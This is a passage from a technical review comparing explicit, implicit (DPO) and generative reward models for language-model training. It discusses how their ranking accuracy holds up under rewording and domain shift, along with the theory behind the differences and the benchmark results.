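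Ties or guesses would give an accuracy of about 0.5, whereas a score of 0.02 means that the model ranks 98 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. This ranking is as informative as one with an accuracy of 0.98, because changing the sign of every reward would make nearly all the pairs correct. The implicit models had therefore learned something that transferred to the paraphrases, but with the ranking reversed. In best-of-n selection, a reward model that guessed would select agreement or disagreement at random, but these models would select disagreement almost every time.

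The reversal may come partly from the first words of the responses. Half of the rejected training responses begin with "My", and so do both of the chosen paraphrases. Training makes "My" less likely as a first word, which lowers the implicit reward of the chosen paraphrases regardless of the opinion they express. The rejected paraphrases begin with "I", and no training response does. Competition between synonyms, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", may also contribute. A token-by-token breakdown of the rewards would show the size of each effect.

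Either way, the models relied on particular tokens. The two chosen and two rejected paraphrases form only four combinations, so the 40 test prompts mostly repeat the same comparisons. Complete reversal happened with all four starting models, but the result gives no estimate of how often ordinary paraphrases cause it.

### Results from six starting models

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 families. Using three seeds per model gave 18 matched comparisons on each test set. Both types of reward model trained for five epochs at the same learning rate, after which both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly.

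The researchers trained one set of models on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. Each test set had 200 pairs. They also checked all 400 paraphrased chat responses by having GPT-5 mini compare them with the originals, and it flagged nine as possibly changing the meaning.

| Training data | Test condition | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
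| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The explicit models did better under both token-level shifts. Under domain shift, the implicit models scored almost ten points higher after chat training, and the two types were about equal after mathematics training. These averages combine quite different results from individual test sets, which the next table lists separately.

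| Test pairs | Trained on chat, explicit | Trained on chat, implicit | Trained on mathematics, explicit | Trained on mathematics, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.487 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.485 | 0.462 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.988 | 0.515 |
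| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.740 |

Small differences in this table mean little. At an accuracy of 0.6, a test of 200 pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The paper's standard deviations don't include this error, because they measure variation between seeds on the same test pairs.

### Rewording of chat responses

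After chat training, the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons on the paraphrased responses. On the translations, where accuracies within a point of each other counted as ties, it was ahead in 13 comparisons for French and 16 for Spanish.

Rewording lowered the implicit models' accuracy by about as much as the explicit models', or by less. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit models. Translation into French reduced it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit models, and Spanish gave a similar result. The explicit models' lead therefore shrank from 10.6 points in distribution to 6.3 under the token-level shift. When Razin and colleagues call implicit models less robust to rewording, they mean that these models are less accurate on reworded responses. Their accuracy was already low on the original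 test responses, which left less room for it to fall.

Razin and colleagues argue that unseen chat responses already count as a rewording of the training responses. If so, the in-distribution gap should narrow with more training data, because the training pairs would cover more ways of wording a good answer. The results of Lin and colleagues are consistent with this. After training on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, their explicit model led in distribution by 2.7 points with Gemma-2B, 2.6 with Gemma-7B and 0 with Mistral-7B. But the two experiments also differ in starting models, training time and β, so the amount of data may not explain the smaller gap.

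Explicit models also lose accuracy under rewording, by 6.5 to 10.7 points. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found in *reWordBench* that leading reward models lose a lot of accuracy after minor changes to their inputs, and sometimes fall well below chance. The perfect score on the Persona paraphrases came from a much easier task.

### Rewording of mathematical solutions

The gap between explicit and implicit reward models was largest after training on RewardMATH. Both types ranked 97% of the held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models ranked 98.8% correctly and the implicit models 51.5%.

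According to *AceMath* (2024), RewardBench and RewardMATH both use problems from MATH500. For each problem, RewardBench has a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one generated by GPT-4. RewardMATH has a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 and nine incorrect ones from various models.

This construction makes the score of 0.97 less impressive than it looks. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that RewardMATH has only 483 problems, and Razin and colleagues drew their training and test pairs at random. If the pairwise version of the dataset includes all nine pairs for each problem, nearly nine in ten test pairs have the same problem and correct solution as a training pair. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising correct solutions from training, even if it couldn't judge solutions to new problems.

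Because of the same overlap, the RewardBench test measures the effect of rewording fairly directly, since most of the problems are probably familiar and the solutions are worded differently. The explicit models passed it, possibly by using correctness or a surface feature that correlates with it in both datasets.

GPT-4 worded all the chosen solutions in training, but in RewardBench it wrote the rejected ones. An implicit model that has learned to give GPT-4's phrasing a higher probability will tend to overrate the wrong solution. That could be why implicit models were less accurate on these pairs after training on mathematics (0.515) than after training on chat (0.737).

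### The reversal under domain shift

After chat training, the implicit models averaged 0.720 accuracy on mathematics and code, while the explicit models averaged 0.621. About three quarters of that lead comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit model won 14 of 18 comparisons and the explicit model won 4. On RewardMATH, which tests the same kind of problem, the two types tied.

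There is reason to trust scores on RewardMATH more than scores on RewardBench's maths pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* because the correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench differ in style as well as in correctness. They found that a reward model's score on RewardMATH correlates strongly with the results of a policy optimised against it, while its score on the RewardBench pairs barely correlates with them. *AceMath* notes that the correct solutions in RewardBench, which are human-written, are typically shorter and less detailed than the machine-generated incorrect ones, so a reward model that favours short solutions would do well on RewardBench without checking any mathematics.

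An implicit model could easily prefer shorter solutions. Its reward is a sum over tokens, and DPO can lower the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. Suppose that training has made each token of a solution 1% less likely on average. Before multiplication by β, a 100-token solution then has a reward of about −1 and a 200-token solution about −2, so the shorter one scores higher. An explicit model trained on chat may instead prefer long, detailed responses, which would fit its score of 0.513. Razin and colleagues don't test this explanation. One test would be to compare accuracy on pairs where the correct solution is shorter with accuracy on pairs where it is longer.

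The result on code is harder to dismiss. After chat training, the implicit model won 13 of 18 comparisons and tied the other 5. After mathematics training, it won 16 and led by 13.6 points on average. RewardBench's code pairs contrast a working function with a buggy version, so the two responses often share nearly all their tokens. Perhaps the implicit model's sensitivity to individual tokens, a weakness under paraphrase, helps when one wrong token makes a function fail. An explicit model can detect the bug only if it still affects the hidden representation at the end of the response. This explanation is also a conjecture. Razin and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but they suggest that factors other than token-level cues are involved.

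Earlier results make it doubtful that the reversal is general. Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B reward models on the mathematics and code pairs in RewardBench's reasoning category. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model scored 73.6% and the explicit model 62.0%. After training on UltraFeedback, the dataset that Razin and colleagues used for chat, the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit model 71.7%. The explicit model also scored higher after training on HH-RLHF. The outcome seems to depend on the training dataset and perhaps on its size. Yong Lin is an author of both papers, so a difference between research groups probably doesn't explain the conflicting results.

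After training on RewardMATH, both types averaged close to chance (0.5) under domain shift, but both were well above chance on code and slightly below it on the four chat sets. The implicit models were lowest on paraphrases, at 0.433. The four chat sets are versions of the same 200 pairs, so the average counts one failure on chat four times and the success on code once.

Studies from 2026 provide more evidence about explicit reward models than about how they compare with implicit ones. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained explicit models with 8 billion parameters on labels from much smaller reward models, then tested them on other datasets for the same broad goal, such as helpfulness. A model trained on HelpSteer3 did well on that dataset's own test pairs but much worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data. In another case, a Qwen model beat the smaller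 model that had labelled its data by 1.48 points on the training dataset's test pairs but by only 0.52 on a second harmlessness dataset. A linear head therefore does not guarantee that preferences transfer, even when the task stays the same. *RMGAP*, a 2026 benchmark of varied preferences, includes both types of model, and an explicit Tulu-3 model scores higher on it than its DPO counterpart.

### Building for new wording or new domains

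A builder who expects familiar tasks in new words should choose an explicit reward model. The evidence is consistent across the Persona responses, the chat paraphrases and the mathematical solutions, and it agrees with the theory. Even a team that already has a DPO model can train a separate explicit model for scoring with little compute. Lin and colleagues needed about 36 GPU-hours to train one with 7 billion parameters on the roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and about twice as long for DPO. The builder should still test the explicit model on paraphrases, and on translations if users write in other languages, because its accuracy could drop by ten points on them.

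Neither type is a safe default for a new domain. For code, an implicit model is worth trying even if it did worse on chat. For other domains, it makes sense to train both and compare them on labelled pairs from the new domain, with correct and incorrect responses that come from similar sources and are similar in length.

Comparing the accuracy of two reward models requires more than 200 pairs. If the two models prefer different responses in 30% of the pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 200 pairs and 1.7 with 1,000. If both models have an accuracy near 0.5, as they did on chat after training on mathematics, the builder needs training pairs from the new domain more than a different way of computing the reward.

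## Rival explanations for the weaker implicit reward model

Implicit reward models rank reworded responses less accurately than explicit ones, possibly because they depend on particular tokens. A more intuitive explanation is that their task is harder. An implicit reward is a log-probability, so raising the reward of a good answer also makes the model more likely to write it, and writing good answers is usually harder than recognising them. Other researchers point to vocabulary size, the amount of data or the reference model.

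### Why writing may be harder to learn than judging

Developers who train an explicit reward model and then use it in reinforcement learning usually get a better policy than those who run DPO on the same preference pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why, since the reward model contains no information beyond those pairs and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. They prove that, under idealised conditions, both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions.

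They attribute the difference in practice to a generation-verification gap, which they illustrate with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a modest number of comparisons can teach that rule. Producing a route requires knowing which way to turn at every cell, so the comparisons have to cover every cell. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so an explicit reward model can find the simple rule. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

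They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. To rule out differences between optimisers, they used DPO for both the offline and online versions. The offline version trained on the original pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, scored them with an explicit reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever share of the preference data they used. Nearly tripling the number of online training pairs barely changed the result, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from the quantity of samples.

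The advantage almost disappeared when writing was about as easy as judging. For two-word summaries, it shrank to about 1 point. It also vanished when the measure of quality was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows it can simply copy it. (The ROUGE-L result could have a simpler cause, because a reward model that never sees the reference may predict the overlap badly.)

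*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that generating high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones. It suggests that implicit reward models generalise worse because DPO trains them to generate.

### A verifier that can hardly write

Razin and colleagues reply that a model can rank responses without being able to write them. An implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, so a response can have a high reward and still be extremely unlikely.

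They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it gives every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect response to the same prompt. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if its probability of generating a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's.

The proof constructs a suitable model by multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β) and leaving the other probabilities unchanged. It then divides all the probabilities by their new total so that they sum to 1. This division lowers every reward by the same amount, so each correct response still scores exactly δ above each incorrect one. Because the new total is greater than 1, no probability grows by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

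Suppose δ = 1, β = 0.1, and the reference model writes a correct response one time in a billion. The factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the new model writes a correct response about one time in 45,000, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

A corollary extends this to problems of growing size. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its probability of a correct response falls no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the prompt's length. Multiplying the probability by a constant can't slow a faster decline to that rate. So if the reference model is not an efficient generator, an implicit reward model can be a verifier without becoming an efficient generator.

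However, how much writing ability a model gains by learning to verify depends heavily on β. The margin condition means that training has raised the probability of every correct response relative to any incorrect one by a factor of at least exp(δ/β), so the odds of writing a correct response must rise by at least the same factor. If β is 0.01 and δ is still 1, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, and a model that started at one in a billion would almost always write correct responses. An implicit reward model can avoid gaining this much writing ability if its margin is smaller, since ranking accuracy only requires a margin above zero, or if it ranks correctly only the kinds of responses it will be given and not every possible string of tokens.

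### The Hamiltonian cycle test

To see what happens in training, Razin and colleagues used a task involving Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed cycle is easy to check by looking up each link, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network.

They generated random networks of ten points, each with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed such a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not. They trained both types of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs, with β = 0.01 and three random seeds, and tested the models on 200 more.

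| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The difference in test accuracy was fewer than three pairs out of 200, so the two types did equally well. The researchers also sampled one response from the implicit models for each of the 1,200 prompts, and none was a Hamiltonian cycle. Other network sizes, learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

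The models had no successes in 1,200 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.25%. A random ordering of ten points follows a given cycle about once in 180,000 attempts, so the models could have become much better than chance without the test detecting it. But a model that ranks 99% of pairs correctly and writes a correct answer less than 0.25% of the time doesn't need to write well to rank well.

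The implicit reward is a sum over the points in the list, so a model could plausibly rank well by making a point less likely when no link connects it to the previous one. Routes sampled from such a model would mostly follow real links, but most of them would miss a point or get stuck.

The test responses contain the same ten numbers as the training responses, so a token-based account would not predict a problem here. A generation-verification gap would not predict a problem with the Persona statements, because expressing agreement is easy, yet implicit models ranked 98% of the reworded pairs in the wrong order. Similarly, the implicit models trained on RewardMATH fell from 97% accuracy to about 52% on differently worded solutions to the same kind of problem. The gap can't account for that drop either, because rewording a solution doesn't make the problem harder to solve.

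### Ranking and writing are separate questions

These results concern how well implicit reward models rank responses. A separate question is why policies trained with DPO may write worse responses than policies trained with an explicit reward model. The tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L bear on that question because they compared policies. The Hamiltonian cycle models rank responses well but generate them poorly, as one would expect if a generation-verification gap limits DPO policies. Razin and colleagues accept that such a gap may limit them.

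Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, find that which policy is better when data are unlimited and optimisation is exact depends on what each model can represent.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimal policy | Both routes equally good | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either may be better |

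Experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) were consistent with this. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen but the reward model was perfect. DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen and the whole policy was trained.

A policy class too limited to express the true reward can also make DPO reverse the order of preferences, according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2026).

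Theorem 1 also leaves part of the ranking question open. It proves that a verifier with little writing ability exists, but not that training will find it from a limited number of pairs or that a neural network can easily compute its next-token probabilities.

### The extra work in a token-by-token reward

Swamy and colleagues argue that an implicit reward model has to learn a more complicated function than the reward itself. To match a given reward for whole responses, its next-token probabilities have to account for what is likely to follow each token. In reinforcement learning, a function that does this is called a Q-function.

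Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of the sky and each response has two words. The true reward is 1 if the second word is "blue" and 0 if it is "green", and β is 1. The reference model begins with "Definitely" or "Maybe" equally often. It continues with "blue" half the time after "Definitely", but only one time in ten after "Maybe".

An explicit reward model only has to learn that blue is correct. An implicit one has to learn these contributions:

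| Response | From the first word | From the second word | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely blue | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Maybe blue | −0.26 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Definitely green | 0.20 | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| Maybe green | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.42 |

The totals are right, since blue beats green by 1.0 whatever the first word is. But the model has to make "Definitely" more likely because the reference model more often follows it with "blue", even though "Definitely" has no effect on the true reward. The second word's contribution then has to cancel the first word's contribution exactly.

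Ranking is less demanding because the second-word column alone puts both blue responses above both green ones. An implicit model that left the first word's probabilities unchanged could therefore still rank every blue–green pair correctly. It would make mistakes only on pairs with the same second word, which should tie.

Shi and colleagues derive a difference in sample size from this extra work. In their task, responses have two tokens, d features describe the first token, and the true reward depends on only k of them. The second token's contribution is known in advance. The right next-token probabilities for the first token can depend on all d features, because they also reflect what the second token is likely to add. With n preference pairs, the mean squared error in the reward margins is, up to constants,

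k ln d / n for an explicit reward model and d / n for an implicit one.

If d = 1,000 and k = 10, the first expression is about 14 times smaller than the second.

The result is hard to apply to real reward models. The explicit model reaches the faster rate with an estimator limited to k features, and finding the best k is impractical when d is large. For a more practical estimator, the paper proves an error of at most about √(k ln d / n). But its lower bound for the implicit model applies only when n is at least on the order of d². With d = 1,000 and a million pairs, the practical estimator's bound is about 0.008 and d/n is 0.001, so the proof doesn't show that this estimator has an advantage. The error is also averaged over the training pairs, so it doesn't measure accuracy on new wording. Razin and colleagues object to the unusual form of the models and to an estimator designed for one particular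 reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that both are specific to the task.

Their experiment is closer to practice. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, and the explicit models did better relative to the implicit ones as the number of pairs fell. This fits their theory, but it would also happen if implicit models depended on specific tokens, because a smaller dataset covers fewer ways of wording a good answer.

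### Capacity, vocabulary and the softmax

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* gives two more reasons for weak implicit rewards. One is that fitting the DPO objective requires a model with more capacity. The other is that DPO works on the probabilities of individual tokens, and learning these is inefficient because the vocabulary is large and most of its tokens are rare. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and hidden representations of 4,000 numbers, the unembedding matrix has 400 million weights, whereas a linear head has 4,000.

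Capacity is unlikely to explain the results of Razin and colleagues. Both types of reward model fitted their training pairs about equally well, yet they differed on new responses. Capacity could still matter for smaller models or much larger datasets.

The workshop paper addresses the problem by removing the log-softmax, so that the reward depends on the tokens' raw scores instead of their log-probabilities. It reports that this makes implicit reward models more effective, and suggests the change for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that relies on implicit rewards.

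The analysis of a single training step suggests why this could help, whatever the size of the vocabulary. With fixed hidden representations, raising the raw score of one token changes only that token's row in the unembedding matrix. The coefficient ρ then has no probability terms: it is 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others. Making "absolutely" more likely would no longer lower the reward of "definitely", so the model would tie the reworded pair that an implicit model ranked in reverse.

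A tie is better than a reversal, but the model still would not have learned anything about the new words. Because raw scores are not log-probabilities, the change also means that the trained model is no longer automatically the best policy for its own reward. That property is a large part of DPO's appeal.

### Intermediate tokens and the reference model

Explicit and implicit reward models differ in two other ways that could affect accuracy. An implicit model uses the hidden representations before every token, each of which covers only part of the response, and its reward also depends on a reference model.

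Razin and colleagues tested both differences with reward models trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. They gave one explicit model the average of the hidden representations at all positions in the response, and they removed the reference from one implicit model, so its reward was ln π(y | x). Both variants behaved much like the originals. The explicit models did better on reworded responses, and the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. The test covers only one starting model. They also note that intermediate representations could still mislead an implicit model when the last token changes the meaning of the whole response.

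Swamy and colleagues found a larger effect of the reference model. On unseen pairs of summaries, their explicit reward models were the most accurate, followed by implicit models without a reference and then by those with one. The reference may therefore lower accuracy in some settings, but removing it did not make implicit models as accurate as explicit ones in either study.

Their comparison of explicit and implicit models is less well matched than that of Razin and colleagues. Both types were trained for one epoch, but the explicit models had a learning rate ten times higher and half the batch size. The implicit models may simply have learned less from the same pairs.

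### Which explanations are compatible with dependence on tokens

The Hamiltonian cycle results are inconsistent with the strongest form of the generation-verification account, in which a model has to write well before it can rank well. The account and dependence on tokens could still both help explain why DPO policies are weaker.

The sample-size argument is also compatible with the token account. An implicit model may have more to learn, and what it learns may carry over poorly to new words. More training pairs would help with both problems, so a smaller gap between implicit and explicit models on larger datasets doesn't show which problem matters more. The vocabulary argument overlaps with the token account because both concern how DPO updates individual tokens.

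However, implicit models did better on code, whether they were trained on chat or on mathematics. None of the accounts that say implicit rewards are harder to learn explains this, because a reward that is harder to learn should usually be less accurate on code too. Dependence on tokens is at least compatible with the result, since a single wrong token can break a program.

Testing very short responses could help distinguish between the explanations. If responses are one token long, the reward and the next-token scores are equally complicated, so Swamy and colleagues would expect no gap. But Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues predicts a gap in this case if the test words are new and the hidden representations stay fixed. A good first test would use the two-word summaries and measure ranking accuracy separately for those with familiar words and those with new ones.

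## Reward models that give their judgement as text

A generative reward model uses a language model to judge a response, either with a single verdict token or with a written critique. This design uses the response's words only as input, so it avoids implicit rewards' weakness under rewording. Written critiques also help on unfamiliar mathematics and code, because the model can work through a problem before giving its verdict. But they can take more than a hundred times as much compute as a linear head, and surface features of a response can mislead them too.

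### From a Yes token to a written critique

The simplest version asks whether the response is correct and uses the probability of Yes as the reward. Razin and colleagues train it with the loss

−ln π(Yes | chosen response) − ln π(No | rejected response),

which treats each response as a separate classification example and never compares the two.

A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both responses and predicts a label, A or B. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct label. The judge doesn't score responses individually, but a developer can compare each response with a fixed reference response to get a score. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, point out that if the judge prefers the response with probability p, then ln[p / (1 − p)] serves as the Bradley-Terry reward difference. However, the judge's preferences need not fit any set of scores. It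 could prefer one response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The winner of a best-of-n search would then depend on the order of the comparisons.

A reasoning judge writes a critique before its verdict. Developers often sample several critiques of the same pair and take the majority verdict, or average the scores if the verdict is a number. Most preference datasets don't include critiques, so developers train these judges in other ways:

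- They sample critiques from the model, keep those that end in the correct verdict, and train the model to reproduce them.
- They run DPO on the critiques, with a critique that reached the correct verdict as the chosen text and one that reached the wrong verdict as the rejected text.
- They tell a model which response people preferred, ask it to explain why, and train on the explanations.
- They use reinforcement learning and reward the model whenever its verdict matches the label.

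| Version | Input | Output | Cost of a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes token | One response and a question | Probability of Yes | One pass, about the same as a linear head |
| Pairwise label | Both responses | Probability of A or B | One pass over both responses, or two to cover both orders |
| Written critique | One or both responses | Critique, then verdict | Hundreds or thousands of generated tokens, times the number of votes |

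*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one written judgement takes more than 100 times as much compute as a scalar score. With 32 votes, it takes more than 3,200 times as much. Critiques have also become long, with the judges in *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) writing about 4,400 tokens on average.

### Why the Yes token behaves like a linear head

Implicit rewards and Yes-token rewards both come from token probabilities. But the implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the response's own tokens, whereas the Yes-token reward uses the same verdict token for every response. The response can affect it only through the hidden representation h that the network computes after reading the question. Because the softmax denominator cancels,

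ln [π(Yes) / π(No)] = ⟨U_Yes − U_No, h⟩,

where U_Yes and U_No are rows of the unembedding matrix. This is a linear head with u = U_Yes − U_No. If Yes and No take up nearly all the probability, ranking responses by the probability of Yes gives the same order as ranking them by this head. The two designs start from different places, though. A new linear head has to learn its direction from the preference pairs, while U_Yes − U_No already reflects what the language model has learned about answering such questions.

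In an appendix, Razin and colleagues work out what one training step does when the hidden representations stay fixed. The reward of an unseen response z changes by approximately

η π(Yes | z) [γ⁺ ⟨h_z, h⁺⟩ + γ⁻ ⟨h_z, h⁻⟩],

where h_z, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations for the unseen, chosen and rejected responses. The coefficient γ⁺ is never negative. If only Yes and No have any probability, and p stands for the probability of Yes, the two coefficients simplify to

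γ⁺ = 2(1 − p_z)(1 − p⁺) and γ⁻ = −2(1 − p_z)p⁻.

When all three probabilities are 0.5, the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, and the reward changes by 0.25 η ⟨h_z, h⁺ − h⁻⟩. This is the formula for a linear head with a different constant, so what the model learns from one response carries over to paraphrases with similar representations.

The coefficient γ⁻ can become positive if the model assigns much of its probability to tokens other than Yes and No, for example because it tends to begin its answer with "The". Similarity to a rejected response then raises the reward. Training should soon correct this, since it moves probability from those tokens to Yes and No.

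The experimental results match the analysis. The Yes-token models correctly ranked every pair of paraphrased statements of agreement and disagreement, which the implicit models had ranked in reverse. The next table compares Yes-token models with linear heads in the larger experiment, with results averaged over the same six starting models.

| Training data | Test condition | Yes token | Linear head |
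|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 0.714 | 0.752 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.666 | 0.665 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.616 | 0.621 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 0.979 | 0.971 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.918 | 0.988 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.563 | 0.505 |

Like the linear heads, the Yes-token models did worse than implicit models on mathematics and code after chat training. Small differences between the two columns may come from the loss function, because the linear heads used Bradley-Terry and the Yes-token models used the classification loss above.

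After training on mathematics, the Yes-token models gave two responses to the same prompt from another domain rewards that differed by only 0.25 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.76 for linear heads. This could matter for reinforcement learning, because a policy trained on the Yes-token rewards would get a weaker signal about which of its responses to prefer.

Outputting only a verdict token therefore does little to improve transfer to a new domain. Judges that see both responses together or write out their reasoning have improved it more.

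### Early evidence that reasoning helps

In 2024, Mahan and colleagues made one of the first comparisons between reward models that write critiques and those that don't. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested them on RewardBench. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, a Bradley-Terry model, a pairwise judge without critiques and a reasoning judge trained with DPO all reached 73–74% accuracy. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the judge without critiques 78.9%, both ahead of the Bradley-Terry model. Reasoning helped most on the safety pairs, where the reasoning judge scored 91.0% and the best model without critiques scored 81.8%.

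Part of this transfer came from the starting model. Without preference training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already did well on RewardBench if it wrote a critique first (the paper gives its accuracy as 75.2% in one place and 77.8% in another). The same setup reached only 67.8% on UltraFeedback.

The gap was much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of multi-step solutions in mathematics, code and logic. The Bradley-Terry model ranked about 94% of held-out pairs correctly and the reasoning judge 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the Bradley-Terry model fell below chance, while the reasoning judge scored 87.2%. The untrained judge scored 76.6%, higher than the trained judge without critiques (70.8%).

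Formatting could explain why the Bradley-Terry model fell below chance. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer3 paper that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that had learned to prefer headings would fail on these pairs even if its ability to judge mathematics were unchanged.

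Majority voting over 32 critiques added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. If the critiques' errors were independent, a judge that is right 72% of the time would be right more than 99% of the time after 32 votes. Most errors must therefore recur when the model judges the same pair again, so extra votes can't remove them.

### Where the critiques come from

Two reasoning judges in the same study had almost the same in-distribution accuracy but transferred very differently. One learned through DPO from its own critiques, while the other learned from explanations a model wrote after seeing the correct verdict. The table gives their accuracy in per cent over three rounds of training on UltraInteract, with 32 votes.

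| Round | Own critiques, UltraInteract | Own critiques, RewardBench | Explanations, UltraInteract | Explanations, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 79.9 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 90.2 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

A builder who looked only at UltraInteract would choose the second judge after round 3, although it is 21 points worse on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations differ from what the judge would write on its own, so it can imitate them on familiar pairs but not on new ones. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was twenty times higher for the judge trained on explanations. A high learning rate can damage abilities the starting model already has.

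### Pretraining on unlabelled responses

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, improved transfer without critiques by adding a stage before preference training. They took 400,000 prompts with two responses each, ignored the preference labels, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate both responses from the prompt. They then trained the model on labelled pairs to judge which of two responses was better.

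This second stage uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct label to 1 − ε instead of 1. The other label gets ε, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. Let d be the raw score of the correct label minus that of the other label. With a softmax over these two labels only, the probability of the correct label is σ(d), and the loss is

−(1 − ε) ln σ(d) − ε ln σ(−d) = −ln σ(d) + εd,

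because ln σ(−d) = ln σ(d) − d. The first term has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalises large values of d. Unlike the plain loss, the smoothed loss has a minimum, where σ(−d) = ε. For ε = 0.1, that is at d = ln 9, or about 2.2, so training no longer pushes the scores apart without limit. (Scalar reward models can use label smoothing too.) The judge is still not a scalar reward model, because d comes from a single representation of both responses and not from two separate rewards.

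On test pairs from the training dataset, a scalar model scored 69.3%, an ordinary pairwise judge 66.8% and GRAM 70.4%. On RewardBench, the scalar model scored 74.1%, the ordinary judge 80.0% and GRAM 85.1%. Label smoothing without the extra pretraining raised the ordinary judge's RewardBench score only to 80.7%, so most of GRAM's gain over that judge came with the extra pretraining.

Unlabelled responses from the target domain were especially useful. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% without pretraining, 67.4% after pretraining on responses that included no summaries, and 74.7% after pretraining on summaries. Developers could use this method when they have many responses from a new domain but few labels.

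It is less clear why the ordinary pairwise judge transferred better than the scalar model. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading a prompt and two responses at once makes the task harder and so discourages overfitting. After chat training, Yes-token models, which see one response at a time, transferred no better than linear heads. This is consistent with the second response making a difference, but the two studies also differ in their training data, losses and test pairs.

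### Reasoning at a larger scale

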